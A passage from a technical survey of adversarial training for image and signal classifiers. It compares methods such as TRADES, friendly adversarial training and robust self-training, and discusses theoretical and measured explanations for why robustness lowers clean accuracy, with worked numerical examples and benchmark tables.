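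Here $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the labels. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

Suppose there are two possible labels and two candidate networks. Network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 on the unaltered input and 0.48 on the attacked one, so the attack succeeds. Network B gives it 0.60 and 0.55, so the attack fails. For network A, the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.80 = 0.223$ and the divergence is $0.80\ln(0.80/0.48)+0.20\ln(0.20/0.52)=0.218$.

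| Network | Cross-entropy | Divergence | Loss at $\beta=1$ | Loss at $\beta=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: confident, fails under attack | 0.223 | 0.218 | 0.441 | 1.528 |
| B: hesitant, withstands the attack | 0.511 | 0.005 | 0.516 | 0.541 |

At a weight of 1, training favours network A even though it fails under attack. At a weight of 6 it favours B.

The second term in TRADES, unlike the one in the weighted average, doesn't contain the correct label. If the model gets an unaltered input wrong, this term rewards it for giving the same wrong answer under attack, and only the first term pushes it towards the right one. Because the second term needs no label, developers can also apply it to unlabelled data. The divergence and its gradient are both zero when the input is unchanged, so the attack has to start from a slightly shifted copy.

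Zhang and colleagues tested the weight $\beta$ on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 20-step PGD at a budget of about 8. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only six. On handwritten digits, an easier task, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by about a quarter of a point.

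They also trained a larger network with a weight of 1 and got 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% under 20-step PGD, against 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. However, PGD can overstate robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) retrained both methods on a ResNet-18 and tested them with AutoAttack at a budget of 8. Compared with plain adversarial training, TRADES had 3.2 points lower clean accuracy (79.7% against 82.9%) and 0.9 points higher robust accuracy (47.6% against 46.7%).

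That trades one kind of accuracy for the other, and changing the training budget might have the same effect. Hou and Liu cite a 2020 finding by Gowal and colleagues that plain adversarial training with a different budget can match the balance of such redesigned losses. TRADES did better in another of Wang and colleagues' tests, on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. A larger network reached 51.1% clean accuracy with TRADES and 47.8% with plain adversarial training, and about 20.0% under AutoAttack with either method.

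### Friendly adversarial training

PGD normally takes all its steps, even if the second one already fooled the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, stop it soon after the first wrong answer and call the method friendly adversarial training. If the model first fails at step $t_{\text{fool}}$, the attack stops at step

$$\min(t_{\text{fool}} + \tau,\; K)$$

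where $K$ is the maximum number of steps and $\tau$ is a small number of extra ones, usually between 0 and 3. If nothing fools the model, the attack runs to the end.

The three-weight classifier from the first section gives its input a score of 0.7, and the score falls by 3.5 times the distance the attacker moves each feature. With a budget of 0.4, five steps of 0.08 lower the score to 0.42, 0.14, −0.14, −0.42 and finally −0.70. Ordinary PGD returns the last input, which is as far on the wrong side of the decision boundary as the original was on the right side. The friendly version stops at −0.14 if $\tau=0$ and at −0.42 if $\tau=1$.

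Stopping the attack early should preserve clean accuracy because a full attack can push an input deep into a region where ordinary inputs of another class lie. The model then has to give different labels to inputs that it represents in nearly the same way, and may misclassify ordinary test images as a result. An input that has only just fooled the model lies close to the decision boundary, so a small adjustment to the boundary can correct the error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. The network's internal representations of the two classes overlapped heavily under 20-step PGD and much less when the attack stopped at the first wrong answer.

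The attacks also become harder as training proceeds, without a schedule, because PGD needs more steps to fool a better model. Early epochs therefore take less computation. The risk is that the model trains on too few of the worst inputs. With no extra steps ($\tau=0$), clean accuracy was highest but robust accuracy was lower than with $\tau=1$. Beyond $\tau=2$, clean accuracy kept falling while robust accuracy levelled off. The number of extra steps is therefore another setting for trading clean accuracy against robust accuracy, although the last few steps of a standard attack seem to reduce the first more than they improve the second.

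On CIFAR-10 with a large network and a budget of 8, friendly training reached 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for plain adversarial training. The robust difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so friendly training gained two points in clean accuracy with no measured loss of robustness. Combined with TRADES at a weight of 6, early stopping raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 86.6% but lowered robust accuracy from 56.6% to 56.0%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took the comparison figures from earlier papers instead of retraining those models, so differences in the training recipe may explain part of the gain. They also tested only against FGSM, PGD-type attacks and C&W, which are all gradient-based, so the results don't show how friendly training would perform under AutoAttack.

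Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, restrict where the training attack may act instead of how long it runs, leaving unchanged the pixels that matter most for recognizing the object. People can mark these pixels, or a hardened network can select the smallest set that accounts for half of its gradient's total size. Redgrave and Czajka report better clean accuracy with robustness maintained under AutoAttack. The method carries the risk described in the previous section because a real attacker can change the protected pixels too.

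### Recent methods under AutoAttack

Many settings can raise clean accuracy while lowering robustness, so a higher clean score alone is not progress. A method improves the balance if it raises both accuracies, or raises one without lowering the other, compared with a baseline trained in the same way and tested with the same strong attack. Three recent methods have higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under PGD than plain adversarial training. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. The comparison changes for two of them under AutoAttack.

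| Source | Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Plain, half weight on attacked inputs | 82.4% | 47.0% | – |
| Xue and colleagues | Conflict-aware | 86.6% | 74.4% | 35.2% |
| Hou and Liu | Plain | 84.1% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| Hou and Liu | Threat-conditional, always set to 8 | 87.4% | 45.2% | 25.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Plain | 82.9% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
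| Wang and colleagues | Robust alignment | 83.7% | 54.6% | 47.9% |

Only rows from the same source are comparable. Plain adversarial training of the same kind of network scored 31.3% under AutoAttack in one paper and 46.7% in another. That gap of about 15 points is larger than the AutoAttack difference between any new method in the table and its own baseline.

**Conflict-aware adversarial training**, which Xue and colleagues presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2025, changes how training combines two gradients, one for reducing the loss on ordinary inputs and one for reducing it on attacked inputs. These gradients can conflict, and in their experiments the conflict grew with the attack budget. The method replaces averaging with a rule that adds just enough of the ordinary gradient to the adversarial one to bring the cosine of the angle between the result and the ordinary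 gradient up to a chosen value, such as 0.8. If the cosine between the two original gradients is already higher than that, the method uses the ordinary gradient alone.

Suppose the ordinary gradient is (1, 0) and the adversarial one is (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.2, 0.4), and a small descent step using it reduces both losses. The conflict-aware rule gives (1.07, 0.8), which is at a right angle to the adversarial gradient, so a small step reduces the ordinary loss and leaves the adversarial loss almost unchanged. With its parameter set to 0.8, the rule keeps every update within 37 degrees of the ordinary gradient. Its 27-point gain in robust accuracy under PGD is surprising, because such a rule seems likely to favour ordinary accuracy.

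The other tests suggest that PGD was failing to find harmful changes. When the budget rose from 8 to 32, accuracy under PGD fell only from 74.4% to 70.3%, although the larger budget allows far more damaging changes. AutoAttack cut accuracy to 35.2% at a budget of 8. Xue and colleagues' tables give no matching AutoAttack figure for the plain baseline, so the size of any real gain is unclear.

The check for gradient masking used Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An ordinary network kept 70.3% accuracy under it, more than either of the plainly hardened networks. Ordinary networks normally have almost no resistance at this budget, so the test was probably too weak to rule out masking. The gain in clean accuracy is credible, but the claim of a better balance is not yet established.

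**Threat-conditional networks.** Hou and Liu give the network the attacker's budget as an extra input. A small module converts the budget into a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's internal features, so one model can act like several specialized models. Training samples budgets from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and can sample 0 (an unaltered input) more often than the others.

Raising the share of unaltered inputs from a fifth to a third improved both clean and robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose from 92.08% to 92.77%, and robust accuracy at a budget of 8 rose from 43.45% to 44.85%. In a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the same change raised clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered robust accuracy from 48.27% to 46.63%. The robust figures all come from 20-step PGD, so the smaller network's apparent gain in robust accuracy has not been confirmed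 by a stronger test.

The network reaches these clean figures only when someone tells it that there is no attack, and few defenders would know that. With the budget input fixed at 8, the best version of the ResNet-18 had 87.4% clean accuracy and an AutoAttack score of 25.3% at a budget of 8, six points below plain training at that budget. Plain training at a budget of 4 did better on both measures, with 88.5% and 26.8%. For the larger network, the AutoAttack score was 24.5%, against 37.5% for plain training at 8. Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the best plain model at every budget under all three of their attacks, but their AutoAttack figures support this only at a budget of 1.

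**Robust alignment.** Wang and colleagues studied the training images that the model gets right but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can flip. They found that weakening the training attacks on these images hardly changed robustness and could improve clean accuracy, while weakening them on the other images severely reduced robustness. Their method therefore uses small, fixed changes for the easily flipped images and full attacks for the rest. Friendly training has a similar effect because it stops PGD soonest on the inputs that are easiest to flip.

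One method adds a second loss term based on two differently cropped or otherwise transformed copies of each image. The method attacks both copies and blends the results. The loss term encourages the model's output for this blend to match its outputs for the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. This is meant to make the model's output change gradually with the input.

On the ResNet-18, the method raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.2 points over plain training, averaged over three runs, and both gains exceed the reported variation between runs. On WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy stayed at 87.5% and robust accuracy rose from 51.0% to 51.8%. On a related 18-layer network, adding the method to ReBAT, a stronger existing training recipe, raised clean accuracy from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%.

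Both numbers improve under the same strong test, but only slightly. An earlier method that also trains for consistency between transformed copies scored 83.4% and 47.7% on the ResNet-18, which is within the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues also rank methods by the average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy, which weights the two equally. A defender who rarely faces attacks might prefer an older method in their comparison, with 84.1% clean accuracy and 49.8% under AutoAttack.

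## Why accuracy on ordinary inputs can fall

The ResNet-18 networks with the best AutoAttack results in the previous section had clean accuracies of about 84%, while ordinary training reaches about 95%. Researchers disagree about whether such a gap is unavoidable. Some attribute it to the features that make models accurate, and others to a shortage of data, the training methods, or attack budgets that are too large. The right remedy for a defender depends on the cause. More data helps only if a shortage of data is causing the loss, and training against a narrower set of attacks helps only if the excluded attacks were causing it.

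### Useful but fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the loss can be unavoidable, because a model may owe part of its accuracy to evidence that an attacker can fake. They prove it for an artificial classification task in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

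The weak features are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. In an example with $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts its mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong side moves the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so the sign of the average is then right 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

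Their theorem covers every possible classifier for this task, with any amount of training data. If $p$ is at least 0.5 and less than 1, and the attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of at least $2\eta$, then a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

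The proof uses the fact that the attacker can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Usually the strong feature then still points to the true label while the weak ones point the other way. Ordinary inputs show the same disagreement 5% of the time, and on those the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make mistakes on only 1% of all inputs, which is at most a fifth of the inputs where the features disagree. On the other four fifths it must follow the weak features, and that is the wrong choice under attack. The attacker can create this disagreement on 95% of inputs, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, right. (It gets none of the remaining 5% right, because it has already used up its permitted mistakes.)

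A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. In this task, lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% raises the highest possible robust accuracy from 19% to 95%.

Tsipras and colleagues found something similar with real images when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. They also trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few pixels, these classifiers were more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised accuracy on clean images but lowered robustness.

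People are a counterexample to the idea that robustness must reduce accuracy, since they recognize objects accurately and small pixel changes do not fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because those models use brittle features that people ignore. Even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, a current model may depend on brittle features and lose accuracy when adversarial training stops it from using them.

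### Too little data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that when data is limited, adversarial training can increase the error on ordinary inputs even if the best predictor makes no errors on either ordinary or attacked inputs.

The simplest case is a linear model with three features. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose correct answer is 1. Infinitely many sets of weights fit this input, and the analysis assumes that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0, 0, 1). Now add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1. Training on both inputs gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), which moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1 but moves the second away from its true value of 0.

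The effect on ordinary accuracy depends on how much each feature varies. If the features are uncorrelated with mean squares $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the average squared error is $\lambda_1$ before the input is added and $0.25\lambda_1 + 0.25\lambda_2$ after. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. With both equal to 1, it falls to 0.5. The added input had the right answer in both cases. The error rose in the first case because the preference for small weights selected, among the weights that fit the data, ones with an error on the feature that varies most.

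Enough data removes the loss of clean accuracy, because once the inputs determine every weight, the training method has none left to choose. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they used more labelled images.

The additional images don't need human labels. In robust self-training, a developer first trains an ordinary network on the labelled data and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. The developer then runs adversarial training on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never increases the ordinary error and makes the robust error equal to the ordinary error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that the method also removes most of the loss of accuracy in a curve-fitting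 problem. The CIFAR-10 results below use 500,000 unlabelled images, a WideResNet-28-10 and a budget of 8.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Plain adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Plain adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

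Both accuracies rose by several points, which is strong evidence that a shortage of data causes part of the loss. However, the ordinary network also improves when it gets the same images. Against that fairer baseline, plain adversarial training with the unlabelled images lowers ordinary accuracy by 4.6 points, down from 7.9 without them. A much larger collection might remove the rest of the loss, but these results don't show that it would.

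Robustness may be harder to learn than ordinary accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm always finds a perfectly accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes more data.

### The distance between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) attribute the drop in accuracy to training methods. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance between images of different classes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the classes of a large photograph collection into broader ones.

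| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

These figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the perturbation budget, so changes within the budget cannot make two images of different classes identical.

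If all possible members of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate under any attack budget below $r$. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. This works because an attack smaller than $r$ leaves the input less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between training images of different classes is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the normal distributions used by Tsipras and colleagues overlap, so inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close.

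Yang and colleagues measured distances in a sample of images, but the theorem depends on the distance between all possible members of the classes. In high dimensions, a sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the artificial task above, with its 10,000 weak features, two inputs with different labels nearly always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The test would require a difference of only 0.12 for a budget of 0.06. The sample would pass, even though the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues rules out a classifier that is 99% accurate on both ordinary and attacked inputs. The separation of CIFAR-10 images is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution.

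In one experiment on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under a 10-step PGD attack, its accuracy was about 50 points lower on test images than on training images. The network had enough capacity to fit both the ordinary and the attacked training images, but what it learned did not fully carry over to new ones.

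Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. On SVHN, they tested it with a version of robust self-training that uses only labelled data. Clean accuracy rose from 92.4% to 95.2%, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary network with dropout, and robust accuracy rose from 51.4% to 55.2%. On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy of a hardened network with dropout was 86.4%, still more than seven points below an ordinary one. Better training can recover some of the lost accuracy, but dropout recovered little on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset.

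### Large budgets and unequal classes

A budget can also be so large that an attack changes the true answer. Adversarial training then trains the model to give the original label for an input that now belongs to another class, and more data will not help. Tsipras and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.7, about 15 times their usual training budget, to produce visible changes in CIFAR-10 images. They note that changes of this size can change the true class, which would make training against them impossible. This is unlikely to explain the usual accuracy losses on CIFAR-10, where an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.031 is barely visible. The risk is more serious for text, where replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

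Budgets well below that point can still force a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) derive the best possible classifiers for two normally distributed classes under an $\ell_2$ budget. If the classes are equally common, the same classifier is best with and without an attack, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. If one class is rarer, the best robust classifier has a boundary closer to the rare class than the best standard classifier does, which lowers its clean accuracy.

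Suppose two classes lie along a line, with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The class with mean 1 makes up 20% of inputs, and the attacker can move an input by 0.5. The classifier predicts this rarer class when the input exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69, best for clean accuracy | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62.1% |
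| 1.39, best for robust accuracy | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35.0% |

Choosing the robust threshold lowers overall clean accuracy by 2.5 points but lowers accuracy on the rare class by 27 points, so the average can hide most of the loss. The effect can be more extreme with three classes. Dobriban and colleagues describe a case where the best robust classifier never predicts the middle class, and so misclassifies the 30% of inputs that belong to it. In the two-class problem, once the attack budget reaches the distance from the midpoint to a class mean, no classifier does better under attack than one that always guesses the more common class.

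These results hold for any model, even with unlimited data, so better training cannot remove the trade-off. But they depend on the data following overlapping normal distributions, and nobody knows how closely real images fit that description.

### Smoothness

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, gives a more general condition. For any classifier $f$, write $R(f)$ for its clean error rate and $R_\epsilon(f)$ for its error rate under attack. Then

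$$R(f) + R_\epsilon(f) \;\ge\; \Pr\left[\text{an allowed change to the input alters the answer of } f\right]$$

If an attacker's change to an input alters the classifier's answer but not the correct label, the old and new answers cannot both be right. If an attacker can do this on 30% of inputs, the classifier's clean error and robust error must therefore add up to at least 30%. Since robust error is never below clean error, robust error must be at least 15%. A classifier can be both accurate and robust only if some highly accurate predictor is smooth, meaning that its answers stay nearly constant under changes within the attacker's budget.

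This condition helps explain why the earlier results disagree. A smooth and accurate classifier exists when the classes are well separated, but in the artificial task with weak features, every very accurate classifier depends on an average that the attacker can reverse. Bahmani also derives how large a budget linear regression can tolerate. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and the signal-to-noise ratio is fixed, the tolerable $\ell_\infty$ budget shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so with 100 times as many features the attacker needs to change each one only a tenth as much.

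High-dimensional data need not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Bahmani describes work by Javanmard and Mehrabi (2024) on data in which a few hidden variables generate many measured features. If the hidden variables affect the measurements strongly enough relative to the attack budget, the most accurate ordinary classifier becomes almost fully robust as the number of features grows. Images may have this structure, but ordinary networks trained on them are not robust, so those networks are probably not close to the ideal classifier. Bahmani warns against generalizing from models in which a simple predictor is nearly optimal.

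Recent work has not settled the question. In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues call the trade-off inherent to adversarial training, then cite theoretical reasons to doubt this. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists fragile features and unlabelled data in its account of causes and remedies. On CIFAR-10, data and training methods explain part of the lost accuracy. Fragile features could explain some of the rest, but nobody has measured how much.

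### What a smaller attack set guarantees

A defender who trains against only the attacks that matter in a field replaces a large set of changes with a smaller one inside it. Theory offers one firm guarantee here. Let $A_S(\theta)$ be the average worst-case loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ when the attacker can use the changes in $S$. Suppose every change in $S_1$ is also in $S_2$, and let $\theta_2$ be the parameters that minimize $A_{S_2}$. Then

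$$A_{S_1}(\theta) \le A_{S_2}(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

$$\min_\theta A_{S_1}(\theta) \;\le\; A_{S_1}(\theta_2) \;\le\; A_{S_2}(\theta_2) \;=\; \min_\theta A_{S_2}(\theta)$$

The first line holds because an attacker with fewer options cannot do more damage. The second line applies the first to the best model for the larger set. The lowest achievable worst-case loss is therefore never higher for the smaller set.

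Clean loss appears nowhere in this proof. Suppose a developer has to choose between two malware detectors with these error rates:

| Detector | No attack | Small attack set | Large attack set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 10% | 40% |
| B | 5% | 12% | 20% |

Training favours detector A when the attack set is small and detector B when it is large. The lowest worst-case error is 10% for the small set and 20% for the large one, as the proof requires. But A has lower clean accuracy than B. Real training adds uncertainty because it neither finds the worst attack exactly nor fully minimizes the loss.

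Training against a smaller set of attacks can help a great deal if it lets the model use features that the attacker cannot change. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker who can shift all 10,000 weak features limits robust accuracy to 95%. If the attacker can shift only half of them, the average of the other 5,000 is right 98.3% of the time, with or without an attack. The loss in clean accuracy, relative to using all the weak features, then falls from about five points to less than two. This gain depends entirely on the attacker being unable to shift the other 5,000 features.

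In experiments with nested budgets, clean accuracy mostly falls as the budget grows, as in Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 results. Tsipras and colleagues found a small exception on MNIST, where training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 gave 99.41% accuracy, compared with 99.31% for ordinary training. Larger budgets lowered accuracy to 97.79%. The gain at 0.5 amounts to ten of the 10,000 test images and could be chance.

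### When adversarial training raises clean accuracy

Ordinary training is adversarial training in which the only allowed attack leaves the input unchanged. With unlimited data and perfect minimization, ordinary training would reach the lowest possible clean loss, and adversarial training could at best match it. Adversarial training can therefore improve clean accuracy only when data is limited or training is imperfect.

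When training examples are scarce, altered inputs can serve as extra ones. Training on them teaches the model to ignore certain changes that don't affect the answer, which ordinary training would need more data to do. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered inputs when the training set was small, especially for handwritten digits. The gain shrank as they added data and eventually became a loss. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, possibly because ignoring small pixel changes matters less for recognizing those objects.

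This seems to conflict with Raghunathan and colleagues' finding that the accuracy loss shrinks with more data. They describe a theoretical result by Min and colleagues (2020) that could reconcile the two findings. Against a weak attacker, the gap between robust and ordinary training first grows with dataset size, then shrinks, and disappears with unlimited data. The two experiments may have covered different parts of this pattern, although Min and colleagues confirmed the pattern only in simulations.

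The effect on ordinary accuracy depends on the kind of change made to the images as well as the amount of data. Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about a tenth of the image size, choosing the worst of ten random versions each time. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy against a search over such changes rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. A test set might well contain slightly tilted photographs, so training on them also helps when there is no attacker. Random rotations and shifts, with no search for the worst one, gave 95.1% clean accuracy, so the gain came from the variety of images and did not require an adversary.

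An application at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has both scarce data and a carefully defined set of changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network that helps operators of the Large Hadron Collider align crystals that steer stray particles into an absorber. As a crystal rotates, two monitors record radiation from lost particles. The network classifies short windows of these signals by whether the crystal is steering the particles properly, partially or not at all. Experts had labelled only 1,689 windows.

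The "attacker" here is noise, and the threat model copies how noise arises in the instruments. One part of the change affects both monitors together, as a fluctuation in the beam would, and a smaller part affects each monitor separately. Each signal's standard deviation sets the scale of the change. The attack also runs through the system's preprocessing, which rescales each window and pads short ones with zeros. When Fink and colleagues instead attacked the preprocessed data directly with one uniform budget, the network appeared to have only 9.5% robust accuracy. The figure rose to 76.7% after they discarded changes that could not occur in the real system.

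The ordinarily trained network was fine-tuned on newly generated PGD examples that followed the threat model. The perturbation budgets in the table are percentages of each signal's standard deviation.

| Shared noise, separate noise | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 5%, 1% | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 10%, 2% | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 20%, 4% | 39.2% | 57.8% |

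Robust accuracy rose by 4.7 to 18.6 points. This measure counts windows on which the attack failed to change the network's answer, even if that answer was already wrong. Clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points, which Fink and colleagues attribute to the fine-tuning examples acting as extra data. They also say that fine-tuning gave better clean and robust accuracy than full adversarial training, but they don't publish those figures.

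The clean gain is one test window out of 296, from 278 correct answers to 279. The comparison also lacks a network given the same amount of extra training on ordinary windows. The result is good evidence that hardening against realistic noise reduced this network's clean accuracy little or not at all, but a one-window difference is too small to establish an improvement. The robust gains are much larger, at 14 to 55 windows, but they were measured only against PGD and on the same kind of noise that the network saw in training.

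## The measured cost for image classifiers

Researchers who publish a hardened image classifier usually report its clean and robust accuracy, but not how accurate the same network would be after ordinary training. Bunzel made this comparison for the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench, the public ranking based on AutoAttack. The comparison covers four threat models. On CIFAR-10, the attacker has either an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 or a weaker $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1). The $\ell_\infty$ budget is also 8 on CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in 100 classes, and 4 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

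### Which ordinary model to compare with

The size of the loss depends heavily on which ordinary model is the reference. The table's last three columns give the mean loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Hardened models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean AutoAttack accuracy | Loss against same architecture | Loss against median ordinary model | Loss against best ordinary model |
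|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.92 | 11.41 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.04 | 7.11 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 13.96 | 24.34 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.52 | 9.48 | 17.88 |

The same-architecture losses come from the 90 hardened models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy after ordinary training. Of these, 41 are in the first row, nine in the second, ten in the third and 30 in the last. The median and best ordinary models come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published benchmark results.

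Comparing against the best ordinary model gives a larger gap because that model usually has a better design as well as ordinary training. On ImageNet it reaches 91.0%, while the ordinary versions of the 30 hardened architectures average 81.6%, so 9.4 points of the 17.9-point gap would remain even if adversarial training did not lower accuracy. The same-architecture comparison is the right one for measuring the effect of the training method. But a company choosing a classifier can pick any design, so the accuracy it gives up may be closer to the larger figure. Comparing each hardened model with the best ordinary one available by its year of publication makes almost no difference, since ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already reached 99.4% in 2019.

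Bunzel compared another 94 models with stand-ins that had related architectures. Including them changes the mean loss to 7.59 points in the first row, 3.50 in the second and 17.47 in the third. The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.47 is probably too high. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its stand-in. This implies that the stand-in has 95.34% accuracy, exactly the benchmark's figure for the same stand-in on CIFAR-10. A similar ordinary network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so a CIFAR-10 accuracy seems to have been used by mistake. The 13.96-point loss from direct matches is more trustworthy, although it is based on only ten models.

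The loss also varies widely around the averages. Among direct matches on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, it ranges from 2.2 to 15.8 points. A few of the 184 models with any kind of match are more accurate than their reference, by at most 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, all of these comparisons rely on stand-ins. On ImageNet, Bunzel used accuracies from an original training recipe for some architectures instead of a later, improved one, so the ordinary models may have been capable of higher accuracy.

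Bunzel collected published accuracies and did not retrain the models, so differences in training recipes affect the whole benchmark. About a quarter of the hardened CIFAR-10 models in the first row also used extra training data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that extra images improve ordinary networks too, so comparing those hardened models with an ordinary network trained without extra images understates the accuracy lost to hardening.

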